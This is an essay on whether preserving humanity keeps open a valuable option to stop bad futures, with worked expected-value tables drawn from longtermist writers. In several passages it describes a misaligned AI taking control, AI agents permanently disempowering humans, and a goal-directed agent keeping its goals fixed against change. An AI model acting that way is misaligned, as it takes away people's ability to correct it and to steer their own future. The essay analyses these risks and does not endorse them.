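# Does the option value of human survival depend on wise successors? An objection to the case for reducing extinction risk, and the replies

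## The argument that survival keeps a choice open

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until one knows more. A city that cannot decide what to do with an old building has a reason not to demolish it yet, because it can still do so later. Some philosophers have applied the same reasoning to human survival. They argue that if people today cannot tell whether the long future will be good or bad, they should make sure humanity survives, so that later, better informed generations can end or change that future if it turns out badly.

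The argument comes from longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are a primary moral concern. It concerns only those effects, and leaves aside the fact that extinction would kill everyone alive, which most people think is reason enough to prevent it. The argument is useful mainly to people who are not already sure that the future will be good.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and s-risk

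Human extinction means that no humans are left. Existential catastrophe is a wider term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to establish it, defined an existential risk in a 2013 paper as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently and drastically limit how good its future can be. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify, even if everyone survived. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, explains that people who study these risks use the wider term because they worry at least as much about outcomes that would be similarly bad without killing everybody.

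On Bostrom's definition, every extinction of intelligent life is an existential catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord instead defined an existential catastrophe in 2015 as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, points out that whether extinction is a catastrophe in this sense depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the future would have held mostly suffering, then extinction, however terrible for those who die in it, does not lower the expected value of the long run. The second definition therefore settles whether we should prevent existential catastrophe but leaves open whether we should prevent human extinction.

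An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, sorts s-risks by cause. Suffering might be a by-product of a large project, such as detailed simulations of evolution whose inhabitants can feel pain. Powerful agents might inflict it on purpose. Or it might arise without any agent's involvement, as most wild animal suffering does now, and a civilisation able to relieve it might not try. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, the Alignment Forum wiki entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, counts s-risks as existential risks under Bostrom's definition, since a future with suffering on that scale would also waste the potential of intelligent life. But humanity, or something it had built, would typically have survived and spread in such a future.

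### Why the future might not be good

Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that many people think extinction would be a tragedy but agree less on exactly why. One familiar answer is that extinction would prevent many good lives, which assumes that future lives would be good. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, notes that an effort to secure a long and happy future also raises the chance of a long and miserable one, because it may make the future long without making it happy.

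The present gives mixed evidence about which to expect. In their 2018 essay *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz tried extrapolating today's world to a civilisation that settles space. They favour preventing extinction, but this extrapolation did not lead them to that conclusion. Human lives came out as probably good, since most people report being fairly content, but animals were the difficulty. For every human alive there are three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish, and 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living. There are also between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human, and most small wild animals die painfully after very short lives.

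The total then depends on how much a chicken or a beetle counts. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz weighted each creature by its number of neurons, their model gave space settlement a positive value. When they used the square root of that number, which narrows the gap between a human and a beetle, the value became negative. They had low confidence in their other assumptions too, and thought changing those could also reverse the sign. The result is therefore not strong evidence for optimism or pessimism.

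Better technology does not ensure a good outcome either. By DiGiovanni's figures, the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals every year since 1970, and the annual number had reached about 70 billion by 2020. This happened because the people who built factory farms wanted cheap meat and were indifferent to the animals, not because they were hostile to them.

The same could happen with humanity's successors, meaning the humans, post-humans or artificial systems that later control the course of civilisation. Some might be indifferent actors, whose aims have nothing to do with what we would value on reflection. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the example of a misaligned AI that has taken control and pursues goals its makers would reject. They think successors are unlikely to want the exact opposite of what we want, because there are so many other things to want. But indifferent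 successors could still create vast numbers of sentient minds as tools and ignore whether they suffered.

Other doubts are moral and come from downside-focused views, which in practice put preventing very bad outcomes ahead of creating very good ones. Some people hold such a view because they think suffering matters more than happiness. Others accept the Asymmetry, on which it is bad to create a person whose life contains more suffering than happiness, and at best neutral to create a person whose life contains more happiness than suffering. On the Asymmetry, a trillion extra happy lives do nothing to offset the miserable ones that come with them. Someone who accepts this could be optimistic about how most future people will live and still wonder whether human survival is worth the risk.

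### Bostrom's and MacAskill's versions

Bostrom briefly states the option value argument in a 2013 paper, in a passage that Rozendal quotes in full. Bostrom writes that if we really are unsure of our ultimate aims, there is great option value in protecting, and if possible improving, our ability "to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly". He says the best way to do so is to ensure that there will be a later humanity with "great powers and a propensity to use them wisely", which requires preventing any existential catastrophe.

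William MacAskill made the bolder claim in his 2014 doctoral thesis that even people whose moral view implies that extinction would be good have strong reason to prevent it in the near term. He argued that the stakes are very high because humanity could last a very long time. Extinction is irreversible, but if humanity survives, he writes on page 240, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct in the future", or, more realistically, of greatly reducing the population. He also expects moral progress to continue over the next few centuries, giving people then better evidence on whether extinction would be good or bad.

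He supports this with a model. Suppose you are 80% confident that each additional person makes the world worse by one unit of value, and 20% confident that each makes it better by one unit. Suppose also that humanity would last another two million years, the median lifespan of a mammal species, with ten billion lives in each century, or 200 trillion in total. On your present beliefs, extinction now looks better than survival by (0.8 − 0.2) × 200 trillion, or 120 trillion units.

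But suppose that 300 years of research would settle the question, and that 30 billion people would be added in that time. There is an 80% chance that adding them was a mistake, for an expected loss of 24 billion units. There is a 20% chance of discovering that adding people is good, in which case humanity still has its 200 trillion lives ahead of it, for an expected gain of 40 trillion. The expected gain from waiting is more than 1,600 times the expected loss.

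MacAskill concedes that research will never bring certainty on this kind of question, but he doesn't think the argument depends on it. The people of the next few centuries make up roughly 0.02% of everyone still to come, and he puts the chance of a change in our moral view over that time at 1% or more. But the model works only if whoever learns the answer acts on it. In MacAskill's general account of information, too, learning something is valuable only if it might change what one does, so someone too stubborn to change his plans gains nothing by it.

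Rozendal sets out Bostrom's version as four premises and a conclusion, which run roughly as follows:

1. We are profoundly unsure what our ultimate aims should be.
2. If we are that unsure, it has great option value to keep, and ideally to improve, our ability to recognise value and steer by it.
3. So keeping and improving that ability has great option value.
4. Preventing extinction keeps that ability, and ideally improves it.
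5. So preventing extinction has great option value.

The third step follows from the first two, so the argument rests on premises 1, 2 and 4. Rozendal goes after premise 2. An asset normally has high option value when its owner is unsure about needing it later and could not get it back once lost. Human civilisation passes on both counts. But option value also depends on how far somebody will be able to choose later, on better information, and Rozendal thinks the argument is weakest here. (The complaint seems to fit premise 4 at least as well, since survival keeps the ability to steer only if the survivors have it.)

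Rozendal also replaced Bostrom's term "existential catastrophe" with "extinction". Bostrom's term includes futures in which humanity survives but goes permanently wrong, so his advice is partly to avoid foolish successors. A case for preventing extinction alone doesn't include that advice, so it has to allow for the possibility that the successors will be foolish.

### What makes the choice valuable

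Humanity can still choose extinction later if it survives now, but extinction is irreversible. Rozendal qualifies this slightly, since another civilisation might evolve while Earth remains habitable for complex life, probably for another few hundred million to a billion years. Still, nobody would be able to look at new evidence and decide to reverse the extinction.

A small example shows how the asymmetry produces value. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and survival leads with equal probability to a future worth +10 or a future worth −10. If nobody can intervene, the expected value of survival is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0, the same as extinction. If a perfectly reliable later chooser can see which future is coming and stop the bad one before it does any harm, the bad future is worth 0 instead of −10, and the expected value of survival rises to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. This increase is the option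 value, and it comes entirely from avoiding the bad future, since the good one is worth the same as before.

The chooser in this example has only the option to stop, meaning they can halt or forgo space settlement, or civilisation itself, if they judge it bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use "option value" in this narrow sense. They focus on space settlement because a civilisation spread over many planets would contain far more beings than one confined to Earth, and so would account for nearly all the value or disvalue they expect. Bostrom means the broader option to steer, which is the ability to change course in any way as one learns more. The difference can be large, since a chooser who could turn the −10 future into a second +10 future would raise the expected value of survival to 10.

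Neither option lasts forever. Lock-in is an event after which values, institutions or the distribution of power become very hard to change. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives possible examples, including a handover of control from humanity to AI, a permanent world government, and the division of resources beyond Earth. After such an event, successors might see that things were going badly and be unable to do anything about it.

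The argument also requires a standard for judging whether a successor's decision would be better than ours. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use reflected preferences, the moral preferences a person would hold after ideal reflection. People differ on what counts as ideal. One person might want to become far more intelligent and then spend millions of years on philosophy, while another might want to keep roughly the same moral intuitions and just learn more facts. Either way, the standard supports deferring to successors only to the extent that we have reason to think they will decide better than we would.

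Where that condition holds, the argument applies to people with very different values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option to stop has some value on nearly every moral view. DiGiovanni describes how the argument might apply to someone whose best guess is that reducing s-risks matters most. That person might still put preventing extinction first for now, so that humanity survives long enough to reflect and perhaps find that something else matters more.

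Brauner and Grosse-Holz nevertheless concluded that the option adds only modestly to the case for preventing extinction. Rozendal reached a similar conclusion a year later and shared that part of the thesis separately as *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*. Rozendal noted that the arguments were not new and that he had first learned them from people at the EA Foundation, an effective altruism organisation. The objection is that the option helps only if successors are wise enough to see that the future is bad, care enough to act, and have enough control to do so. Futures controlled by such successors would mostly go well anyway, so the option adds little expected value.

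## Why the choice tends to be missing where it is most needed

In the usual examples of option value, whoever keeps an option open also decides later whether to use it. The *Option value* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gives an example from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that will make one widget a year. Widgets sell for $200 now, and next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $773, so the firm should be willing to pay up to $173 for the option to wait.

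Now suppose the firm has to leave next year's decision to a manager who will build the factory whatever the price is. The price still becomes known, but it doesn't affect the decision, so waiting is worth about $545, less than building at once.

People who prevent extinction today are closer to this second firm, because other people will decide whether to settle the galaxy, and the option's value depends on who those people are. On 24 October 2023 a contributor called Winston collected several statements of the objection in a forum post, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*. One reader replied that the argument is strongest for somebody who will personally make the later choice, though even that person might become selfish or lose their ideals before then.

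### What successors would need

Brauner and Grosse-Holz would leave the decision about space settlement only to successors who would make it better than we could. What would make their decision better?

Our successors might have better values than ours. We and our ancestors would find many of each other's moral views disgusting. People in each era have tended to think their own views obviously correct, so we should probably be less sure of ours than we feel. But our successors' values have to be better by the standard of what we would prefer after reflection, and their reflecting carefully doesn't guarantee that. The reader who replied to Winston's post also imagined paperclip maximisers, hypothetical AIs that want only to make paperclips, pausing for a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue before filling the universe with them.

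Successors might also know what the rest of the universe contains, forecast better and reason more clearly than we do. This can partly make up for values that don't quite match ours. Suppose we care only about X, and successors care equally about X, Y and Z. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that letting them decide might still produce more X than deciding ourselves, because they would know much more about how to get it.

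Understanding can come too late, though. In a thought experiment by Rozendal, you have one hour to decide whether to press a button that would end all sentient life. You don't press it, partly because you believe that happiness and suffering take the same amount of energy to create. Thirty years later, scientists prove that suffering takes much less energy than happiness. Rozendal uses the case to show how easily new evidence can overturn an estimate of the future's value. But the button has disappeared by the time of the discovery, so nobody can revisit the decision.

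Successors would then have to act on what they know. People often know what is right and don't do it, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz give diets as an example. Settling space might be extremely profitable, so successors who concluded that it was wrong would have to care enough about others, relative to everything else they want, to give up the profits. That concern would also have to shape major decisions, which today are made through economic and political systems that often produce results few individuals would choose and that give extra weight to the rich and powerful. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect successors to have better tools for making such decisions, but they still count the problem as a reason for doubt.

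Finally, successors would need to coordinate. Settlement can begin if any one group launches, so forgoing it requires every capable group to hold back. Imagine 100 groups that could each settle space, and suppose each is 99% likely to refrain, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refrain is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 1,000 groups, it is about 0.004%. Even if nearly every group had good intentions, the groups would still need some way to bind one another.

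A single world authority could bind everyone, but one strong enough to stop every launch could just as easily force through a terrible project. Coordination therefore helps only if the people in charge have decent values.

### Why small improvements may create no option

In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's account, successors might need to surpass us in only one respect to decide better than we would. To forgo settlement, however, they would have to pass a threshold in every relevant respect, and that threshold might be quite high. A civilisation with admirable values has no option to stop if it can't prevent one company from launching, and neither does a perfectly coordinated civilisation that sees nothing wrong with settlement.

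They conclude that a little progress doesn't help, since the option to stop appears only once successors are past the threshold. That is true in any particular future where successors would still fall short, but it is less clearly true of our own efforts, because we don't know how far from the threshold successors will be. Suppose we could score them from 0 to 100, thought every score equally likely, and put the threshold at 80. They would have a 20% chance of passing. Raising their score by one point would make no difference in most futures, but it would lift the overall chance to 21%. So small improvements can still be worth making, even though each will probably have no effect on whether successors have the option to stop.

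The threshold also applies only to stopping. Successors who would never give up settlement might still pass a law protecting the minds they create, which takes far less restraint. Brauner and Grosse-Holz know this, and say they counted the general benefits of learning and adapting in another part of their estimate.

### Able and motivated

Rozendal reduces these requirements to two. Successors are able if they could significantly change the course of the future, which takes both physical power and coordination. They are motivated if they would want to change course on finding that the future looked bad. This gives four kinds of future:

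| | Motivated | Not motivated |
|---|---|---|
| **Able** | They have the option, but the future probably looks good | They could stop but don't want to |
| **Unable** | They want to stop but can't | They neither want to stop nor could |

The option has value only if our successors are both able and motivated to use it. Such successors would be wise enough to recognise a bad future, and coordinated and powerful enough to prevent it, so Rozendal thinks their future is unlikely to be bad in the first place. The bad futures that worry him come from a humanity that is powerful but unwise, uncoordinated, or both.

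Factory farming suggests what the top right cell might look like, since a society can have the power to stop a harmful practice but continue because it wants the product. The bottom left cell is easier to overlook. Most people in it might be horrified by what their civilisation was doing, but competition between groups would prevent them from stopping it, so a future can be terrible even if nobody in charge is cruel or indifferent.

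The table has no separate category for understanding. Successors could be able and well motivated but still misjudge whether their future was good, so a bad future could end up in the top left cell.

*Extinction risk reduction has little option value* allows for some unusual cases. A wise and powerful humanity might have good reason to think its own extinction would be better, or a small group of altruists might conceivably be able to cause extinction without risking something worse. But extinction would be their highest priority only if they had no other way to significantly improve the future, and people with that much power would usually have a less drastic option.

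Rozendal adds that a small group could misuse the option and end a future that looked wonderful. This is partly why he describes option value as "neither clearly positive, nor big". Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option is very unlikely to have negative value. They and Rozendal disagree mostly because they count different things. Brauner and Grosse-Holz include only successors who forgo settlement for altruistic reasons. Such successors would do harm overall only if they held back in just the cases where we would, on reflection, have wanted them to go ahead. Rozendal counts the power to end humanity, whoever uses it and for whatever reason.

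### The objection in four premises

The reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. The option to stop adds value only if successors would decide better than we would.
2. They would do so, and carry out the decision, only if they were past the threshold.
3. Futures run by successors past the threshold are mostly good even if nobody ever stops them.
4. Most expected disvalue lies in futures run by successors below the threshold.
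5. So the option to stop adds little value.

Premise 1 is close to a conceptual truth, as long as "better" includes being better informed. Successors with exactly our values could still improve on our decision because they would have seen how things were turning out. If they had no advantage over us, we would gain nothing by leaving the decision to them. How often successors will have an advantage is a separate question, and philosophers haven't settled how much weight to give it. The *GPI Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024), from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, still listed how far to defer to future agents, or preserve option value, among its open questions.

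Premise 2 is partly conceptual, since nobody can deliberately stop a bad project without seeing a reason to, wanting to, and being able to. It is also partly empirical, because how much wisdom or self-denial this takes depends on the circumstances. Successors might need very little restraint to forgo settling space if it were ruinously expensive, but a great deal if whoever settled first gained a lasting advantage over everyone else.

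The third premise is a prediction, though it too can look like a conceptual truth, because it can seem that wise and caring people with full control would by definition produce a good future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that successors selfless enough to forgo settlement on moral grounds would probably settle in a relatively good way if they went ahead. For example, they would have reason to treat the minds they created decently. This seems right as a general tendency, but someone willing to make an enormous sacrifice for morality can still have one important moral belief wrong.

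Premise 4 is also empirical. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it plausible that most expected disvalue comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as a misaligned AI. Such agents would make worse decisions than we could now because their goals would be so different from ours. The premise also depends on a moral view, since people disagree about what counts as disvalue. Someone with a downside-focused view might find much to regret in a flourishing civilisation where 1% of people were miserable, and so would place more of the disvalue above the threshold. Brauner and Grosse-Holz allow for this in a small numerical example where even good successors produce a future that is bad on such a view.

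### What deferring costs

In a 2018 passage that Winston reprints, Lukas Gloor used the same link between good successors and good futures to criticise the policy of keeping humanity alive now and leaving moral philosophy and the reduction of s-risks to later generations. He attributed this policy to people who thought that even a 1% to 20% credence in upside-focused views, which in practice prioritise creating very good futures, was enough to make preventing extinction a top priority.

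Suppose we follow this advice and a downside-focused view turns out to be correct. If our successors are careful and altruistic, they will discover this and settle space cautiously or not at all. If they are reckless or selfish, they will ignore it, and so will we have, because we left the decision to them. The policy therefore follows downside-focused ethics "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed, and never otherwise". Gloor says the main worry is that things will go badly wrong before careful, well-meaning thinkers ever have control, not that the future will be in their hands.

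This adds a consideration that the four premises leave out. Even if the option had considerable value, time spent preserving it might have gone towards preventing s-risks directly. Gloor thinks we are plausibly better placed to do that than later generations, since some risks can't be prevented later. Someone could accept that premises 1 to 4 show the option has little value and still recommend deferring if there were nothing useful to do now, but Gloor thinks there is.

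He limits the claim to extinction risks that don't come from AI, and he still thinks option value makes preventing extinction somewhat more important. The limit makes sense because a misaligned AI that killed everyone could go on to settle space itself, so preventing that catastrophe would also remove a possible bad future. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to settle space.

Winston argues more bluntly that the inhabitants of a dystopia probably won't have the ability or motivation to reflect carefully and agree to stop. "If they did," Winston asks, "why would these worlds be so dystopian?" Winston recommends putting some effort into improving the futures in which humanity survives, but doesn't conclude that anyone should consider raising the risk of extinction.

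Winston also doubts that people will reflect and coordinate well even in futures that go fairly well, but says that the objection doesn't depend on this. If he is right, the objection is stronger, because a fairly good civilisation might fail to use the option on the rare occasion when it needed to. Even the futures that avoid dystopia would then contain less option value than the table suggests.

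In the comments under the post, a reader asked why Winston had originally written about existential risks in general. Winston replied that the aim was to also rule out the argument that, as long as we prevent extinction and the lesser kinds of lock-in, future people can coordinate to deal with s-risks themselves. But Winston agreed that the post was really about extinction and promised to edit it. Another reader complained that the title would make people think option value never works. This seems fair, because delaying space settlement until people have thought about it would also keep options open, and it would do so by helping successors reach the threshold instead of assuming that they will.

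### How the power to stop can disappear

A civilisation could be able to change course at first and lose that ability later, which the table does not show. DiGiovanni describes how this might happen if settlement begins before humanity has collectively and thoroughly reflected on morality. The enormous distances between the resulting civilisations could then severely weaken their ability to coordinate on reducing s-risks, or on anything else.

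Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun and around 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and no message can travel faster. Suppose people on Earth change their minds about settlement a thousand years after the first ships leave. They can stop sending ships and broadcast their reasons, but the settlers' descendants may have spent centuries developing different values, and might receive the message only after founding further settlements of their own. If even one of these civilisations disagrees, it can keep expanding. Each new settlement adds to the number of groups that would have to agree, so the problem in the example of 100 groups gets worse over time.

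A civilisation could therefore become wise enough to stop after it had lost the power to do so. It would then be in the bottom left cell of Rozendal's table, where people want to stop and can't. For the objection, this means successors have to be past the threshold early, while a decision to halt would still take effect. MacAskill's model, in which 300 years of research resolve the moral question, implicitly assumes that nobody settles space in the meantime, or at least that somebody could still call a halt afterwards.

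The other route DiGiovanni discusses is AI. If AI agents permanently disempowered humans, they might cause s-risks themselves, and no human could overrule them. We also couldn't expect such agents to adopt better values on their own, even with more time to reflect. An agent that judges every plan by its present goals will generally see a change in those goals as a threat to achieving them, so it has reason to keep them fixed if it can.

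DiGiovanni uses these cases to argue that human values have typically lost control of the future in futures with s-risks, just as they have if humans go extinct. Someone who wants later generations to have a choice should then want to prevent both. That wish doesn't by itself favour work on extinction, and the better priority may depend on which risk is easier to reduce. DiGiovanni could make this argument even if the option were very valuable, so it doesn't require all four premises to be true.

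### Does the conclusion follow?

It nearly does, but the argument relies too heavily on "mostly" and "most". Suppose that only successors above the threshold stop bad futures, and that they always do so before any harm is done. The value of the option is then the expected disvalue of the bad futures above the threshold, which is the sum of each future's disvalue multiplied by its probability.

Premise 4 says that most expected disvalue lies below the threshold. That would be true if 60% lay below it, but the option would then remove the other 40%, which few people would call little. The conclusion needs the stronger claim that nearly all expected disvalue lies below the threshold. Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer plausible reasons for "most" but don't try to establish "nearly all".

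Premise 3, that futures above the threshold are mostly good, does not fill the gap, because it can be true while the option still adds a lot of value. For example, there might be 100 equally likely futures run by successors past the threshold, of which 99 are worth +10 and one is worth −500. Their average value is +4.9. If successors stop the bad one, the average rises to +9.9, about double.

The objection therefore works only if bad futures above the threshold are rare and not enormously bad. The claim that wise successors would act relatively well gives some support to both conditions. It seems to support the second less, because a powerful civilisation could repeat one serious moral mistake across a galaxy.

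Even if the conclusion holds, "little" means little compared with all the disvalue we might expect, and the same amount might not be little compared with the expected value of the future as a whole. For someone who thinks that good and bad futures almost exactly balance, a small addition could be enough to favour survival.

The four premises also don't show that the option has no value. It would have none only if successors never passed the threshold or if those who passed it never faced a bad future, and none of these critics claims either. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that agents will meet the requirements in a "not-too-small fraction" of futures.

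How much the option adds for someone depends on why they are unsure about the future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz contrast two kinds of doubt. Some people trust their successors but don't know whether they themselves would accept a strongly downside-focused view on reflection. For them the option could be very valuable, because successors could work out the answer and act on it. Other people are fairly confident of their moral views but suspect that whoever controls the future won't be altruistic. Deferring the decision about space settlement doesn't help them, because it leaves the decision to the people they are worried about.

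## How much the choice is worth: a worked calculation

Brauner and Grosse-Holz combine these two kinds of doubt in a small example. It concerns someone who doesn't know which moral view they would hold after ideal reflection. They give a 50% chance to a downside-focused view and a 50% chance to a "balanced" view, on which creating good things matters too. They also give a 50% chance that indifferent actors will control the future, and a 50% chance that good actors will, meaning successors who want exactly what we would want on reflection. The numbers are made up. They stand for the value of settling space in each case, with extinction counted as 0:

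| | Indifferent actors | Good actors |
|---|---|---|
| **Downside-focused view** | −100 | −10 |
| **Balanced view** | −5 | +100 |

The −5 reflects their view that indifferent successors would spend most of their resources on things we neither want nor mind, so most moral views would rate such a future fairly close to zero. The −100 reflects the much greater weight that a downside-focused view gives to the suffering those successors would cause along the way. Good actors do very well on the balanced view, but even they would cause some suffering, which no amount of good can offset on the downside-focused view.

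If the two doubts are independent, each of the four cases has a 25% chance, and the average value of survival is (−100 − 5 − 10 + 100) / 4 = −3.75. With the option to stop, good actors who discover that the downside-focused view is right will decide not to settle space, so the −10 becomes 0. Indifferent actors will settle space whichever view is right. The average rises to −1.25, so the option is worth 2.5.

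Survival still comes out slightly worse than extinction here, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz think preventing extinction is actually good overall. The table leaves out some of their reasons, such as the chance that a worse civilisation would settle space in humanity's place.

A perfect chooser, who could stop every bad future before it did any harm, would turn all three negative numbers into 0. Survival would then be worth 25, a gain of 28.75. The option that successors have in this example is worth only about 9% of that gain.

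In a passage in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, Lukas Gloor gives three reasons why some option value remains, and the table already accounts for two of them. One is that some downside risk would remain even after long reflection, which the −10 represents. Another is that if people come to hold upside-focused views after reflection, the future will probably contain more of what those views value. The table includes this by assuming that good actors want whatever turns out to be right. The third reason is that our descendants might make discoveries that completely change how we think about these risks, for example by showing that the greater danger lies in failing to prevent suffering that would occur anyway. The option to stop wouldn't help with that, since successors would have to act to prevent the suffering.

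### It matters which bad futures somebody can stop

Three of the four futures in the table are bad, and successors can stop one of them. The value of the option depends on which one. It would be worth 25 if they could stop only the −100 future, but 1.25 if they could stop only the −5 future, a twentyfold difference.

If the power were equally likely to be in any of the three bad futures, its expected worth would be (25 + 2.5 + 1.25) / 3, or about 9.58. Someone told only that successors can stop a third of all bad futures might expect roughly this value. The true figure is 2.5, because the successors who can and would stop are in charge in a fairly mild case. The objection therefore lowers the estimate by about 7.08.

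| Who can stop a bad future | Average value of survival | Gain from the option |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −3.75 | 0 |
| Good actors only | −1.25 | 2.5 |
| Successors in a third of bad futures, however bad | 5.83 | 9.58 |
| A perfect chooser | 25 | 28.75 |

### A formula for the gain

Brauner and Grosse-Holz make their case in words and examples, as does Rozendal. The reasoning can also take the form of a formula, which neither of them uses. Let V be the value of the future if humanity survives and nobody stops it, with extinction again counted as 0. Let s be the chance that successors would stop that particular future, from 0 if they never would to 1 if they certainly would. Without the option, the expected value of survival is the average of V, written E[V]. With the option, a future keeps its value only if nobody stops it, so the expected value is E[V × (1 − s)]. The gain is the difference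 between the two:

**gain = E[−V × s]**

A bad future has a negative V, so stopping it adds to the gain. A good future has a positive V, so stopping it by mistake subtracts from the gain. In the table nobody ever makes that mistake, and we can look at the bad futures on their own first. If we call −V the badness of a bad future, they contribute:

**P(V is negative) × (average badness × average s + covariance of badness and s)**

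The averages and the covariance cover only bad futures. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It is positive if successors are more likely to stop the worse futures, zero if their power to stop a future is unrelated to how bad it is, and negative if they tend to have that power when the future is only mildly bad.

In the table, the chance of a bad future is 3/4. The average badness is (100 + 5 + 10) / 3, or 38.33, and the average s is 1/3, because successors stop one bad future out of three. Those averages alone would give a gain of 3/4 × 38.33 × 1/3 = 9.58. The covariance between badness and s is −9.44, and 3/4 of that is −7.08, which reduces the gain to 2.5.

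The objection is that this covariance is strongly negative. The option might also be worth little because bad futures are unlikely or not very bad, or because successors can hardly ever stop anything, but those would be different objections. Someone could accept this one and still think that successors will often be wise and powerful, as long as the worst futures are mostly the ones where successors aren't both. Premises 3 and 4 of the earlier argument give reasons to expect this pattern.

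Stopping a bad future never does harm by this measure, so a negative covariance can at most cancel all of the value calculated from the averages. In the table it cancels 74%. To say that the option adds almost nothing, a critic would have to believe that the real figure is close to 100%, or that one of the other terms is also small.

All of the negative covariance in the table comes from the −100. If that number were −15, the covariance would be exactly zero, and if it were −10, the covariance would be slightly positive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz chose a number that makes indifferent actors account for most of the disvalue, so the example doesn't independently support that claim.

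V has to be an estimate of the future's value on the assumption that nobody will call it off. If the estimate already allows for the chance that successors will hold back, adding the gain on top counts it twice. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that option value isn't a separate kind of value, and that a perfect estimate of the future would already include it. They discuss it separately because people easily overlook it.

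The formula also assumes that successors stop in time. If the good actors realised their mistake only after half the harm had happened, they would turn the −10 into −5 rather than 0, and the option would be worth 1.25.

### What happens if we leave the covariance out

In January 2019 an anonymous reader came close to this formula while criticising Marginal Revolution's *The option value of civilization* (2019), a letter that compared civilisation to a call option. A call option is the right to buy something later at a fixed price, so its holder gains if the price rises a lot but can lose no more than the option cost. The letter's writer, CK, thought the future was similarly lopsided, because civilisation seemed much more likely to be wiped out than to become monstrously evil.

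When technicalities (2019) shared the letter on the EA Forum, a commenter, Kit, replied that an option is a right to do something, and that CK hadn't explained where the right came from. Kit suggested that it might come from future generations having some control over whether the world continues. That would be more like a put option, the right to sell at a fixed price, which protects its holder if the market price collapses. But traders' methods for pricing options assume that people can buy and sell the underlying asset, and nobody can buy or sell the future. Kit therefore recommended an ordinary expected value calculation. We multiply the chance that the world is good by how good it would be and by the chance that future people let it continue, then subtract the corresponding product for a bad world.

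Kit called this "a crude simplification". It allows for people stopping a good world by mistake, but it uses a single average chance of stopping for all bad worlds, so it leaves out the covariance. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's table, Kit's method would put the value of survival at 25 − 19.17 = +5.83, when the correct answer is −1.25. Survival would therefore look better than extinction in an example where it is slightly worse.

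The omission also affects some of Kit's practical advice. Kit argued that we should accept some extra risk of bad outcomes in return for an equal potential gain, to the extent that future generations can prevent the bad outcomes. Suppose a new technology had an equal chance of making the future better by 10 or worse by 10. If successors could prevent half of the damage on average, Kit's reasoning would make the technology worth having. But if the damage would happen mainly under indifferent actors, who wouldn't prevent it, we would be taking on the risk without that protection. The technology's value therefore depends on how much power good successors would have in the futures it makes worse.

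### Would the option change anyone's mind?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz set the chance of good actors at 50%. If we vary that chance but keep the two moral views equally likely, indifferent actors are worth −52.5 on average, while good actors are worth 45 without the option and 50 with it. Survival then breaks even with extinction when the chance of good actors is 53.8% without the option and 51.2% with it.

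The option changes the verdict only for someone whose estimate falls between those two numbers, and probably no one can estimate who will control the far future to within three percentage points. The range is similarly narrow for the moral question. If the two kinds of actor are equally likely, a person can give the downside-focused view a credence of up to 46.3% before survival looks bad, and the option raises that limit to 48.7%.

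The gain grows as people become more optimistic about their successors. At a 90% chance of good actors it is 4.5, almost half of the 9.75 that a perfect chooser would add. But someone that optimistic would already value survival at 35.25 without the option, so adding 4.5 wouldn't change what they ought to do. At a 20% chance of good actors, when survival looks terrible and a way out is most needed, the gain is only 1.

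These results depend on putting two moral views on one scale. In the table, −100 on the downside-focused view counts exactly as much as +100 on the balanced view, and it isn't obvious what would justify that. Rozendal argues that being unsure between totalism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and asymmetric views makes it difficult to value even a single possible future. If we multiplied the downside-focused numbers by ten, survival with the option would be worth about −226. If we divided them by ten, it would be worth about +21. The gain from having the option would be 25 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

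However we weigh the two moral views against each other, the option captures at most one eleventh, or about 9%, of what a perfect chooser would add, because −10 is always a tenth of −100 on the same view. We can't tell from the table whether survival is good, or how large the gain is in absolute terms. But the table does support the more modest claim that if the worst futures are ten times as bad as the ones successors would stop, and equally likely, the option misses most of the value a perfect chooser would add.

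### The estimate of 0.07

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also report a model in which option value comes to 0.07 if the 90% confidence interval for the value of the future runs from −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units. They give this result in a single sentence, without describing the shape of the distribution or how often successors stop a bad future.

To judge whether 0.07 is a lot, we can again compare it with the value a perfect chooser would add, but we have to assume a distribution. Suppose the value of the future is normally distributed around zero. A 90% interval from −0.9 to 0.9 then means a standard deviation of about 0.55. Without any option, survival is worth 0 on average, because the good and bad halves cancel out. A perfect chooser would replace every negative value with zero, raising the average to about 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22.

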